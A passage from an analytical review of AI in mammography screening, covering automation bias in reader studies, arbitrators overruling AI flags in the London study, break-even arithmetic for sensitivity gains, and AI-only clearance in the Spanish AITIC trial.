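The second row is odd because readers cleared more of the normal mammograms when the AI gave false prompts. If the prompts had pulled them towards recall, they should have cleared fewer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one example, a normal mammogram on which the AI had marked three regions with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall when they read it without AI, but only two did when they could see the AI's marks. Scores that low may have reassured readers even though the AI had marked the regions.

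Readers may also have become less inclined to recall women, for whatever reason, which would have made them miss more cancers and clear more normal mammograms. In both rows, they recalled fewer women in the second round, which was always the one with AI. A control group reading the set twice without AI would have shown how much of the change would have happened without it. Repetition alone is unlikely to have made a reader miss four or five more cancers out of 14, but the fall to 39% may overstate the AI's effect.

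The eye-tracking results fit the idea that readers search less when the AI shows nothing, though the changes are small. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without, a drop of about 6%. On the wrongly marked normal mammograms, each fixation was slightly shorter with AI, at 0.54 seconds compared with 0.56. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that correct suggestions did not change how readers looked at the images. A 6% drop in fixations seems too small to explain why readers missed nearly half the cancers they had found unaided. Some readers probably looked straight at the cancer but dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

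A Swedish experiment with far more cases had a similar result. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had radiologists assess 758 mammograms, half of them with cancer, by double reading and consensus, first without AI and later with a Lunit system. With AI, the radiologists recalled 16 women with cancer whom they had previously missed, but no longer recalled 39 whom they had previously caught. Sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. In the individual readings with AI, the first and second readers together switched from suspicious to normal 168 times and from normal to suspicious six times. Of the 168 switches to normal, 111 were correct and 57 were for women with cancer. Readers were most likely to dismiss subtle signs, such as a distortion in the breast tissue, and they dismissed more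 small invasive cancers than large ones.

### What a cancer-rich test set does to readers

The Swedish study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also shows why such numbers do not apply directly to a clinic. Its mammograms came from real screening, where the original readers had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and cleared 98% of the healthy women. In the experiment, radiologists reading the same images without AI recalled 81% and cleared only 67%. Nobody had told them that half the women had cancer, but they seem to have realised that many did and recalled women more readily.

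The AI's threshold, by contrast, came from ordinary screening. Its advice moved the radiologists, who were on high alert, part of the way back towards ordinary behaviour, which looks like a loss of sensitivity. Even with AI, they found 284 of the 379 cancers, while the original readers found 232. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues therefore distinguish a general shift towards the AI's balance of misses and false alarms, which a programme might want, from extra mistakes caused by trusting wrong advice. Both effects probably contributed to their results and to those of Taib and colleagues.

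Other features of these experiments could make the bias look smaller than it is in practice. The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases that Taib and colleagues used, and readers who keep seeing obvious mistakes have reason to be wary. In a clinic, the absence of a prompt is nearly always correct, so readers learn to rely on it. Cancers are also rare there, and the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe points out, in an editorial quoted by Hall (2025) in *Mammography Study*, that people miss what they are searching for more often as it becomes rarer. The readers in Taib and colleagues' study also had little experience of working with AI, and nobody knows whether more practice would make them more sceptical or more trusting.

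So the direction of the effect is fairly certain, at least for cancers that the AI misses, but its size in routine screening is unknown.

### The same behaviour with a more accurate AI

A year earlier, an experiment with the same basic method had found that radiologists performed better with AI. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 breast screening radiologists read 150 mammograms, half with cancer, both with and without the AI system Transpara while an eye tracker followed their gaze. The AUC rose from 0.93 without AI to 0.97 with it. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but chance could explain either change on its own.

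Here, too, the radiologists searched less of the breast with AI, fixating on 9.5% of its area instead of 11.1%. They spent more time on the cancers, 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, and the total reading time hardly changed. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers says that low AI scores probably reassured the radiologists and helped them move quickly through clearly normal cases, while high scores prompted a more careful look.

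Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, but the same behaviour is automation bias when the AI has left a cancer unmarked. The difference is mostly how often the AI was right. Taib and colleagues chose a set in which the AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, which summarises Wolfe's editorial, the AI alone did better than the radiologists using it in the study by Gommers and colleagues. Readers benefited from trusting that system, and Wolfe thought they could have trusted it more.

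### How bias and a net gain can coexist

Simple arithmetic shows how accurate the AI has to be for the gains to exceed the losses. Let p be the share of cancers that the AI flags. Then:

overall sensitivity = p × (sensitivity on flagged cancers) + (1 − p) × (sensitivity on unflagged cancers)

Suppose the AI flags 90% of cancers, and its prompts raise readers' sensitivity on those cancers from 85% to 95%. Suppose also that readers' sensitivity on the 10% it misses falls as far as it did in the study by Taib and colleagues.

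| | Flagged cancers (90%) | Unflagged cancers (10%) | All cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 85% | 71% | 83.6% |
| With AI | 95% | 39% | 89.4% |

Overall sensitivity rises by 5.8 percentage points even though readers miss far more of the unflagged cancers.

A reader with 6,000 cases a year and 8 cancers per 1,000 cases would see 48 cancers a year. The AI would flag about 43 of them, and its prompts would help the reader find about four more of these than before. Of the five it didn't flag, the reader would miss one or two more than before. The reader would see an unflagged cancer only about once every ten weeks, and would usually learn about a missed one much later, if at all. Few readers could therefore tell from their own experience that they were getting worse at finding cancers the AI doesn't flag.

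All of the inputs are uncertain. The 90% and the rise from 85% to 95% are assumptions. The 90% is reasonable, because 102 of the 115 cancers (89%) in the German study by Lehnen and colleagues got the highest AI score. The fall from 71% to 39% was measured, but with ten readers and 14 cancers.

The answer depends on these assumptions. With a gain of 10 points on flagged cancers and a loss of 32 on the others, the two cancel out when p, the share of cancers the AI flags, is 32/42, or about 0.76. Below that, the AI lowers overall sensitivity. If the gain is only 5 points, the break-even share rises to 0.86. If it is 3 points, the break-even share is 0.91, and an AI that flags 90% of cancers would slightly lower overall sensitivity.

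The formula also helps explain why the experiments disagree. The set that Taib and colleagues built had a p of 0.65, well below 0.76, so under the same assumptions AI would have lowered overall sensitivity there. In the Swedish experiment the AI by itself flagged 69% of the cancers, and sensitivity did fall. (The comparison is rough, because the 69% refers to scores of at least 40, while the readers saw marks on any region that scored 10 or more.)

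The value of p should be the share of visible cancers that the AI flags, not the share of all cancers, including interval cancers. Some interval cancers were never visible on the mammogram. No reader would have found those without AI, so the AI cannot be the reason a reader misses them.

At least one study outside breast screening has directly counted how often AI improves readers' diagnoses and how often it makes them worse. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without AI. Of 5,264 AI-assisted diagnoses, 477 changed from wrong to right and 32 became less accurate. In breast screening, the best evidence of a net gain is the higher sensitivity with AI in the MASAI trial.

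Even when AI produces a net gain in sensitivity, some women benefit and others are harmed. Sensitivity also gives every cancer equal weight, but results from Lehnen and colleagues, based on small numbers, suggest that the cancers an AI misses may be more aggressive than the extra ones it finds.

### Can a better display reduce the bias?

An experiment led by Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, gives little support for having readers decide before they see the AI's output, which he calls the cheapest available protection against its errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that his team secretly shifted 30% of an AI's suggested categories by one step and gave 200 mammograms to six breast radiologists. When the wrong suggestion appeared first, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When it appeared after they had decided, they abandoned a correct decision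 in 61 of 180 (33.9%), a difference well within chance.

Pathologists may hold on to a first judgement more firmly, but the evidence is hard to compare. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample before they saw an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), wrong advice moved their estimate from the right side of a 25% threshold to the wrong side. In another 29, right advice corrected them. The 560 include assessments where the AI was right, so the experts must have given in to wrong advice more than 7% of the time they received it.

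Reading the images before seeing any AI output might still help with the second route to error, which the Milan experiment did not measure, because readers cannot cut their search short in response to output they have not seen. But a programme would have to hide all the output, including the overall score, since a low score reassures readers before they look at the images. In the study by Gommers and colleagues, as in MASAI, the score was visible from the start, and only the marks stayed hidden until the reader switched them on.

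Vara's safety net alerts readers after they have made their own judgement, so an alert can add a suspicion but cannot lead them to dismiss one. Readers see Vara's "normal" tags before they judge, however, which weakens this protection. Over the years, readers might also search less carefully because they expect the safety net to catch what they miss. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether this happens. Loss of reading skill is a related but separate concern.

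Two other proposals concern the threshold, and they conflict. One is to show fewer prompts. In the study by Taib and colleagues, the median reading took 25 seconds with no prompts and 34 seconds with four or more, so prompts slow reading. But raising the threshold to reduce prompts also leaves more cancers unmarked, and the harm in that experiment came from unmarked cancers.

The other proposal is to lower the threshold so that the AI marks more cancers. Taib and colleagues lean towards this because their readers could dismiss false prompts but did badly without a true one. They add that the change should not increase the number of prompts, but this is close to impossible with the same software, because a lower threshold brings many false prompts for every extra cancer. Readers who see too many false prompts may start to ignore the true ones, which would reduce the AI's benefit on the cancers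 it marks. Even at the low threshold Taib and colleagues used, 10 out of 100, the AI failed to mark the right place in 14 cancers. Better software, or a separate threshold for each make of X-ray machine, could reduce both false prompts and missed cancers.

Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI, have produced contradictory results. In the Milan experiment, they cut the share of wrong suggestions that readers followed from 36.1% to 17.8%. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant benefit. The Milan result deserves some suspicion because the researchers had falsified the suggested category. If the heatmaps still came from the unaltered AI, readers would have seen that they didn't match the suggestion. When an AI really misses a cancer, its heatmap probably won't highlight it either. The readers also saw the heatmaps only in the last of three rounds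 with the same mammograms.

It looks more promising to show radiologists how reliable each AI result is, but this approach is very new. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on a study from the December 2026 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. The display used in the study sorts AI results into reliable positives, reliable negatives and an uncertain zone, where radiologists are advised to rely on their own judgement. Mean sensitivity was 95% with this display, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. Specificity and AUC did not differ significantly, so it is unclear whether the readers became better at telling cancer from healthy tissue or just recalled more women. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, said larger reader studies are needed.

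Sarah Verboom, who led a Dutch study of a similar idea, told Allegretto in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations about which the AI was more uncertain. Handing those cases back to the reader removes the false reassurance but does not make the cancer easier to see. A warning helps only if the AI is uncertain about the cancers it misses. The 65-year-old woman in the German study had a triple-negative cancer with an AI score of 2 out of 10. If the software had also rated that score as reliable, the new display would have given her reader another reason not to look further.

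## What happens when human readers overrule the AI

Readers can also make the opposite mistake and reject the AI's advice when it is right. When AI replaces the second reader, arbitrators can veto any flag that reaches them. In the London study by Warren and colleagues, arbitrators vetoed most of the AI's false alarms, but their vetoes also removed nearly all of its advantage in finding cancers early.

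### Arbitrating 8,732 old cases

The study used mammograms that 50,000 women had at two screening centres, mostly in 2016, and kept 45,602 of them after exclusions. For the same women, it compared double reading by the original two readers with double reading in which Google's AI replaced the second reader. Centre 1 arbitrated only disagreements, and centre 2 arbitrated every case that either reader flagged for recall. Under those rules, 3,449 cases needed arbitration with two human readers and 5,283 with the AI as second reader.

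Twenty-two NHS readers, working in pairs, made new decisions on all of these cases, including the ones without AI, so that any effect of working in a study would be present both with and without AI. Each pair looked at the current mammogram and any earlier one, then at the first reader's notes and the AI's marks, and had to agree on a decision. Only one of the 22 had used AI before. Their training was a ten-minute video, 100 example cases with known outcomes and a short pilot.

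Because the mammograms were old, the researchers knew what had happened to the women over the next 39 months. Cancer had been diagnosed in 723 of them: 352 at the original screen, 136 as interval cancers and 235 at the next screening round three years later (next-round cancers). Counting the later cancers keeps sensitivity close to 50%, because a process that found all 352 screen-detected cancers and no others would score 48.7%. To score higher, it would have to find cancers that the original readers had missed or could not have seen.

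### Before and after arbitration

In the table, "before" counts a woman as recalled if either of the two readings was for recall.

| | Two readers, before | Two readers, after | Reader and AI, before | Reader and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, screen-detected cancers | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Sensitivity, interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Sensitivity, next-round cancers | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
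| Sensitivity, all cancers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

A human reader and the AI together flagged about 124 of the 371 interval and next-round cancers, while two human readers flagged about 51. After arbitration, the counts fell to 31 and 21, reducing the difference from about 73 possible early diagnoses to ten. The remaining difference in overall sensitivity, 1.2 percentage points, could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2).

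Studies that leave out arbitration can therefore overestimate how much AI improves cancer detection. Kelly and colleagues, who tested the same software at five services, calculated that, without arbitration, using it as the second reader would raise detection by 17.7%, from 8.7 to 10.2 cancers per 1,000 women. At the two centres where arbitrators decided the cases, detection was 7.6 per 1,000 with two human readers and 7.8 with the AI.

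The study showed that the AI version was non-inferior, with a margin of five percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. That margin is generous for specificity, since a five-point drop would have meant more than 2,200 extra false recalls among the 44,879 women without cancer. The generous margin did not affect the result, because specificity was slightly higher with the AI.

Some of the loss was unrelated to AI, because the arbitrators also dismissed 26 of the 352 screen-detected cancers when both readers were human. The original process had recalled all of those women, which shows that experienced readers don't always reach the same decision about the same images.

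### Twenty-five to one

The AI flagged 3,124 women who did not have cancer, and the arbitrators rightly overruled it for 2,307 of them. They wrongly overruled it for 93 women who did have cancer: 13 with screen-detected cancers, 28 with interval cancers and 52 with next-round cancers. About 25 women without cancer avoided an unnecessary recall for every woman with cancer who lost a chance of recall.

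As a group, the vetoes look justified, given how many false alarms programmes normally accept. With two human readers, 18% of the women recalled after arbitration had cancer, or between four and five false alarms for each cancer. If the arbitrators had let all 2,400 overruled flags stand, fewer than 4% of the extra women recalled would have had cancer, and the recall rate would have risen from 3.9% to about 9%, which few programmes would accept.

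The arbitrators were much worse at judging which flags to believe. According to the study's figures on AI marks, the software flagged roughly 105 of the interval and next-round cancers. The arbitrators overruled 80 of these (76%) and 74% of the false alarms. The comparison is approximate, because at centre 1 a flag skipped arbitration if the first reader agreed with it. The arbitrators could recognise the cancers that human readers had found the first time, overruling only about 4% of the AI's flags on these screen-detected cancers. But when the AI flagged a cancer that human readers had not found, they were about as likely to overrule it as they were to overrule a false alarm.

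### Right woman, wrong place

The figure of 93 is too high an estimate of the harm from overruling the AI, because in many of these women the AI had marked the wrong part of the breast. Radiologists outside the study had recorded where the cancer was, or where it later appeared, for 84 of the 93 women.

| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and at least one other spot | 20 |
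| One of several cancers | 4 |
| Only the wrong place | 36 |

A recall for the wrong spot might still have led doctors to find the cancer by chance, especially if it was in the same breast. Kelly and colleagues found that when the AI flagged a future interval cancer, it marked the correct breast 88% of the time but the exact lesion only 58% of the time. Still, an arbitrator who sees healthy tissue in the marked area and dismisses the flag has judged that area correctly. Without the 36 women, the ratio of right to wrong vetoes is between 40 and 48 to one, depending on how the nine without a recorded location are counted.

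Other products have the same problem. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* studied women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips. Ten later cancers had an intermediate or high AI score, but the AI had marked the cancer itself in only three cases and another region in the other seven.

The AI may mark the right place even when a person can't see a cancer there. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* examined 120 Norwegian interval cancers with the highest AI score. The marks matched the location of the later cancer in 78% of the 120, but only 21% of the 120 had both a correct mark and a cancer that four breast radiologists, who knew the diagnosis, judged possibly visible. In another review, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, 41% of 46 interval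 cancers were not visible on the screening images even in hindsight. Ultrasound at a recall clinic can reveal cancers that a mammogram does not, so some of the women who were not recalled because readers overruled the AI would probably have benefited from a recall, though nobody knows how many.

### Why readers overruled it

Earlier mammograms, which the arbitrators used but Google's AI does not, seem to have been the main reason. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with about half of all women in AI arbitrations. The arbitrators reported that the images changed their decision for about two-thirds of the women who had them (the paper gives both 65.7% and 71%).

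Comparing a mammogram with earlier ones is normally good practice. In a reader study reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2024), eight readers had a specificity of 91.1% with the previous mammograms and 76.3% without them. But a slow-growing cancer can look much the same as it did three years earlier, and the comparison then wrongly reassures the reader.

The GEMINI evaluation at NHS Grampian in Aberdeen recorded readers' reasons as they gave them (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). An AI system called Mia ran in the background while two people read the mammograms of 10,889 women as usual. If the AI flagged a woman whom the readers had not recalled, human arbitrators looked at her case again. They reviewed 1,345 cases this way and recalled 55 women (4.1%), of whom 11 had cancer. Arbitrators had already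 considered and dismissed four of those 11 before the AI's result was released, so a flag can sometimes change a decision.

| Main reasons for not recalling | Share of 1,290 women |
|---|---|
| No notable change since the earlier mammogram | 53.6% |
| The marked area looked benign | 30.2% |
| Calcium in a blood vessel | 7.0% |
| Scar or change from earlier surgery | 2.6% |
| No lesion seen | 2.4% |
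| Earlier tests of the same area found no cancer | 1.6% |

Nearly two-thirds of these reviews took 30 seconds or less. Most of the listed reasons are quick to check, and three of the 11 cancers were found in reviews that short, so the short reviews were not necessarily careless. Three-year follow-up will show how many of the 1,290 women had a cancer that the arbitrators dismissed.

Readers are probably also less likely to believe a correct mark when an obviously wrong one appears beside it. In the London study, the 93 overruled cancer cases had an average of 1.27 false marks, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer and 0.12 for women without it.

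The arbitrators also had no way to find out why the AI had marked a spot, because they saw a box with no score and no indication of whether the software had detected a mass or a cluster of calcium specks. They were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all AI arbitrations, but that rating may only reflect their disagreement with the AI.

### Mistrust or good judgement?

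After the study, 21 readers answered a question about how much they trusted the AI. Fifteen chose "somewhat", the second-lowest of five options. One did not trust it at all, four trusted it moderately and one trusted it very much. Twelve thought it was unreliable on calcifications, which it marked too often, and twelve thought it was unreliable for women with earlier images.

AI can't add much if readers trust it only when it agrees with them. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who used AI to look for bleeding in the brain. It found that 50.8% trusted the software when it agreed with them and 3.1% when it did not.

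Writing for Google in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026) take the 93 cases as a reason to build experts' trust and explain the AI's results. The best support for the idea that readers trust AI too little comes from the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, as reported in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* Consensus meetings there recalled 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged and 4.6% of those whom only the AI had flagged. Of the recalled women, 3.4% of the first group and 22% of the second had cancer. That works out to about five cancers found per 1,000 flags from a single radiologist and about ten per 1,000 flags from the AI alone.

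The meetings recalled a smaller share of the women flagged by the AI than of those flagged by a single radiologist, but the AI-flagged women they did recall were more likely to have cancer. This doesn't show that the meetings should have recalled more of the women the AI flagged. If the AI flagged a few fairly clear cancers and a great many harmless spots, good arbitrators would recall few women and find cancer in a large share of them. The Swedish study also notes that the signs may be less obvious to a radiologist. To judge the meetings' decisions, we need to know how many cancers were among the flags they rejected, and the Swedish follow-up was incomplete. In the London study, one in 26 of the women whose AI flags were rejected had cancer, before allowing for cases where the AI marked the wrong place.

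Readers also accept flags more readily when the software raises fewer of them. In Aberdeen, the AI flagged an extra 12.4% of all women, and 0.8% of those flags led to a cancer diagnosis. In the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, safety-net alerts appeared in only 0.9% of examinations; readers accepted nearly half of them, and 9% led to a diagnosis. The settings differ in other ways (a German alert could appear before a second person had read the mammogram), but readers' scepticism seems to at least partly reflect how often the software is wrong.

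This need not conflict with the experiments in which readers followed wrong advice. In both the London study and the British eye-tracking experiment, readers tended to err by not recalling women. The AI reassured them when it marked nothing but did not convince them when it marked something doubtful.

### More arbitration, less reading

Replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of ordinary readings. The reduction was 46% when women whose images the AI could not process were included. Arbitrations rose by 142% at centre 1, from 891 to 2,158, and by 22% at centre 2, from 2,558 to 3,125. Women without cancer made up 93% of all the cases that the 22 readers arbitrated, with and without AI.

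Warren and colleagues put the net saving in reading time at 36% at centre 1 and 44% at centre 2, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Under the same assumption, their published counts give smaller savings. The work at centre 1 falls from 50,493 reading-equivalents (46,038 readings plus five times 891 arbitrations) to 33,809, a saving of 33%, and the same calculation gives 34% for centre 2. Kelly and colleagues used this method for five services and got 32%, so a saving of about a third seems the safer figure.

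Some services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate. In those services, AI would save some radiographer time but add to the work of radiologists, who are the staff in shortest supply.

The extra arbitration did help at centre 1, however, where the recall rate fell from 4.3% to 3.7% with the AI and detection did not fall. The AI disagreed with the first reader more often than the second reader had, so more of the first reader's false alarms probably went to arbitration. Centre 2 already arbitrated every proposed recall, and its rate barely changed (4.1% and 4.2%). These results fit the conclusion of *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, that whether AI raises or lowers recall seems to depend on the threshold and the arbitration rule rather than the algorithm.

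### Proposed fixes

Letting the AI use earlier mammograms would address the most common reason for overruling it. ScreenPoint Medical's *Transpara® Temporal Comparison* advertises 37% fewer false positives at a sensitivity of 71% for a product that does this, but the figure comes from the manufacturer's own analysis. Fewer false alarms would mean fewer arbitrations, and readers might take the remaining flags more seriously. But arbitrators dismissed some of the 93 cancers because nothing seemed to have changed, and software that learns to discount unchanged spots might stop flagging those cancers.

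Researchers most often call for better explanations as the fix, but there is little evidence that they help. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies of AI systems designed to explain their results. None had tested whether the explanations helped readers. In one benchmark of common heatmap methods, the hottest point fell on the lesion only 30 to 41% of the time. An explanation that points to the wrong place would give arbitrators another reason to overrule a correct flag.

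An easier option would be to show the hidden score for each box, so that an arbitrator could tell a borderline mark from a strong one. That might stop readers from dismissing some cancers with high scores, but it could equally make them dismiss those with low scores faster. No study has tried it in arbitration.

Raising the threshold would reduce arbitrations and surplus marks, but the AI would miss some early cancers. A centre short of arbitrators might still choose to raise it, since arbitrators dismissed most of those cancers anyway.

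The readers in the London study asked for training and feedback, but useful feedback is slow to arrive. An arbitrator who wrongly dismisses a flag may not find out for three years, and then only if somebody links the new diagnosis to the old decision. Training on old cases with known outcomes avoids this delay, but these readers had already studied 100 such cases.

A more drastic proposal is to recall a woman automatically, without arbitration, when the AI is very confident. The British trial EDITH instead sends very high scores to arbitration. Automatic recall would help only women whose cancers score very high, and in London, most of the cancers for which arbitrators overruled the AI were ones that human readers had not found at the original screen. Automatic recall would also mean that no human made the decision.

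### What the veto gains and costs

Per 10,000 women screened, the London arbitrators' vetoes spared about 506 healthy women a recall. They also took away a chance of recall from about 20 women with cancer, and the AI had correctly marked a cancer in 10 to 13 of them. A programme using this AI at this threshold without the veto would have recalled too many women to be workable, by a wide margin. With the veto, the programme found cancers about as well as ordinary double reading and took less of readers' time, but it did not find them noticeably earlier.

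Part of that harm arises because arbitrators can only recall a woman or give her a normal result. A woman whose flag they overrule gets the same letter as everyone else with a normal result, despite her higher risk. In the London data, about 3.9% of overruled women had cancer within 39 months, compared with 0.8% of all the women who would have had a normal letter under the AI version. Warren and colleagues mention offering some women an earlier follow-up or a different kind of scan, and overruled women would be an obvious first group. This would mean inviting about 526 of every 10,000 women screened to find at most 20 cancers, some of which would not yet show on any scan.

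## Should a human read every mammogram?

A reader can overrule the AI only on mammograms they see. With AI-only clearance, humans would not see most mammograms. Human readers would find a very small number of cancers in those mammograms. People disagree about whether finding those cancers justifies the work, and about what else human reading provides.

### What a human reader adds

Human readers have information that most screening software lacks, such as a woman's earlier mammograms and her history of surgery. In arbitration, though, readers used the earlier images mainly to dismiss the AI's flags. That doesn't help a woman whose mammogram the AI gave a low score. Earlier images could help her by showing that there is a new spot, even if it is too faint to raise the score.

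People and software also miss different cancers. Kelly and colleagues compared two human readers with one human reader paired with Google's AI on the mammograms of 115,973 women, before any arbitration. The reader with AI flagged 231 cancers that the two readers missed, but missed 40 that the two readers flagged. Of those 40, 35 were higher-risk cancers, a group that included every invasive cancer. These results support adding AI, but they are also evidence against removing human readers.

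Readers may also notice when the software starts to fail. Anyone who sees a large, obvious cancer with a score of 2 will probably report it. A subtler decline is much harder to spot. A reader sees about one detectable cancer a week, so if the share of cancers with low scores doubled from 5% to 10%, that reader would see one extra low-scoring cancer every 20 weeks and would not notice the change. A programme might, if it compared the AI's results with the decisions of people who had read the same mammograms.

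The rules mostly favour human reading. The NHS programme requires two human readers, and *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that European guidelines recommend double reading. Professional opinion is also cautious. Katharine Halliday, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, called expert clinical oversight "essential" in the *RCR response to the DHSC’s announcement of funding for EDITH*. Dr. Berg, an American radiologist, told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that neither patients nor providers are ready for AI interpretation without a radiologist's oversight.

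However, oversight does not require a human to read every mammogram. A panel that checked the AI's results every month would also be overseeing it. The main practical reason to stop having radiologists read every mammogram is the shortage of radiologists, which the Royal College of Radiologists raised again in its response to EDITH. EDITH will not settle the question, because at least one radiologist still reads every image in the trial, as Zhang reports.

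### Nearly 20,000 mammograms without a reader

The best evidence for AI-only clearance comes from AITIC, a trial that Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues ran in the screening programme of Córdoba, Spain, from March 2022 to January 2024. Institut national du cancer's *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reproduces the trial's abstract, which gives the main results. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* adds detail.

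The trial applied two reading strategies to every woman's images. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the AI strategy, examinations that Transpara scored 1 to 7 counted as normal without a human reading them, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest.

| 31,301 women | Standard strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that nobody read | 0 | 19,917 |
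| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The AI strategy reduced radiologists' reading by 63.6% and increased cancer detection by 15.2% (95% confidence interval 6.6 to 24.4%). It also increased recalls by 14.8% (9.0 to 20.6%), so it failed the trial's test on recalls, for which the researchers had agreed in advance to accept an increase of no more than 5%. There were roughly 220 extra recalls for 30 extra cancers detected, about the same ratio of recalls to cancers as under the standard strategy. Some programmes would accept that many extra recalls to find the extra cancers.

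The 19,917 cleared examinations included 11 cancers that the standard strategy found, about one per 1,800 examinations. In ten of those 11 cases, only one of the two readers had noticed the cancer, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara.

Finding those 11 cancers took 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 per cancer. Among the examinations with higher scores, the same radiologists needed about 120 readings per cancer. At the Norwegian median of 25 seconds per reading, 3,600 readings take 25 hours. That is a lot of a scarce specialist's time, but a programme with enough readers might reasonably spend it. A single reader for the low-scoring examinations, as in MASAI, would probably have found about six of the 11 cancers with half the readings.

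AITIC tested two changes together, which makes clearance look better than it is. The AI cleared some mammograms without a human reading them, and it supported the radiologists who read the rest. Leaving a mammogram unread cannot find a cancer, so the gain in detection must have come from the AI support. The AI strategy found 54 cancers that the standard strategy missed, but it missed 24 that the standard strategy found. The AI had cleared 11 of those 24, and radiologists with AI support had read the other 13 and not recalled the women. The trial paper sets only the 11 against the 54, and ScreenPoint Medical repeats that argument. A programme could use the AI support without the clearance. It would still find the 54 and probably some of the 11, though readers who saw a low score might dismiss several of them.

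The result also depended on the type of X-ray. With ordinary two-dimensional mammography, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, and the recall rate rose by 1.3 percentage points. With three-dimensional tomosynthesis, neither rate changed much. Yet nine of the 11 cancers that the AI cleared were on tomosynthesis examinations. Based on OncoDaily's workload figures for each type, about one in every 1,000 tomosynthesis examinations that the AI cleared contained a known cancer, compared with about one in every 5,400 two-dimensional ones. Eleven cancers are too few to establish that ratio precisely, but a clinic that uses tomosynthesis has less reason to rely on AITIC's overall figures.

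Like the PRAIM calculation, these counts leave out cancers that nobody found. Because the trial used both strategies for every woman, it cannot show whether clearance leads to more interval cancers. A randomised trial that used only one strategy for each woman could show this.

Another argument for clearance is that having people read low-scoring mammograms may provide little control. A rule can require readers to open each image, but it can't ensure that they search as carefully as they would without the low score. Still, readers in the German PRAIM study found 20 cancers in examinations that the AI had tagged as normal, so their quick readings probably had some value, despite the false alarms they caused.

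A clinic that copied AITIC today would be using Transpara outside its approved purpose. Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, states that neither the software's FDA clearance in the US nor its CE certificate in Europe covers autonomous use, and that decisions about patients should not be based on the software alone.

### Letting the AI decide only when it is confident

The clearance rule in AITIC depended only on the AI score. Sarah Verboom and her Dutch colleagues have proposed a different rule, under which the AI decides only when its confidence is high and two radiologists read all other mammograms.

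Sending only uncertain cases to people requires a second number, alongside the risk score, that measures how certain the software is about that score. One general way to measure this is to run several versions of a model on the same image and compare their scores. If they agree that the risk is low, the woman gets a normal result. If some versions give a low score and others a medium one, the case goes to people. A confident high score leads to recall, so the AI would make some recall decisions by itself, which it never did in AITIC.

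On stored Dutch mammograms, the rule would have cut radiologists' reading by about 38%, with almost no change in recalls or detection. That is well below the 63.6% cut in AITIC, partly because mammograms with low but uncertain scores still go to two readers. The rule has the same weakness as displays that rate the AI's reliability, since the software can assign high confidence to a result that misses a cancer, and under this rule nobody would then look at the image.

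*Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, from October 2026, tested five ways of reading, including the opposite division of labour, in which the AI made the final decision in uncertain cases. The gain it highlights came from another of the five, which combined the radiologist's and the AI's decisions in those cases and raised the AUC from 83.0% to 88.4%. This fits the finding that people and software miss different cancers, and suggests that hard cases need both.

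### What women want

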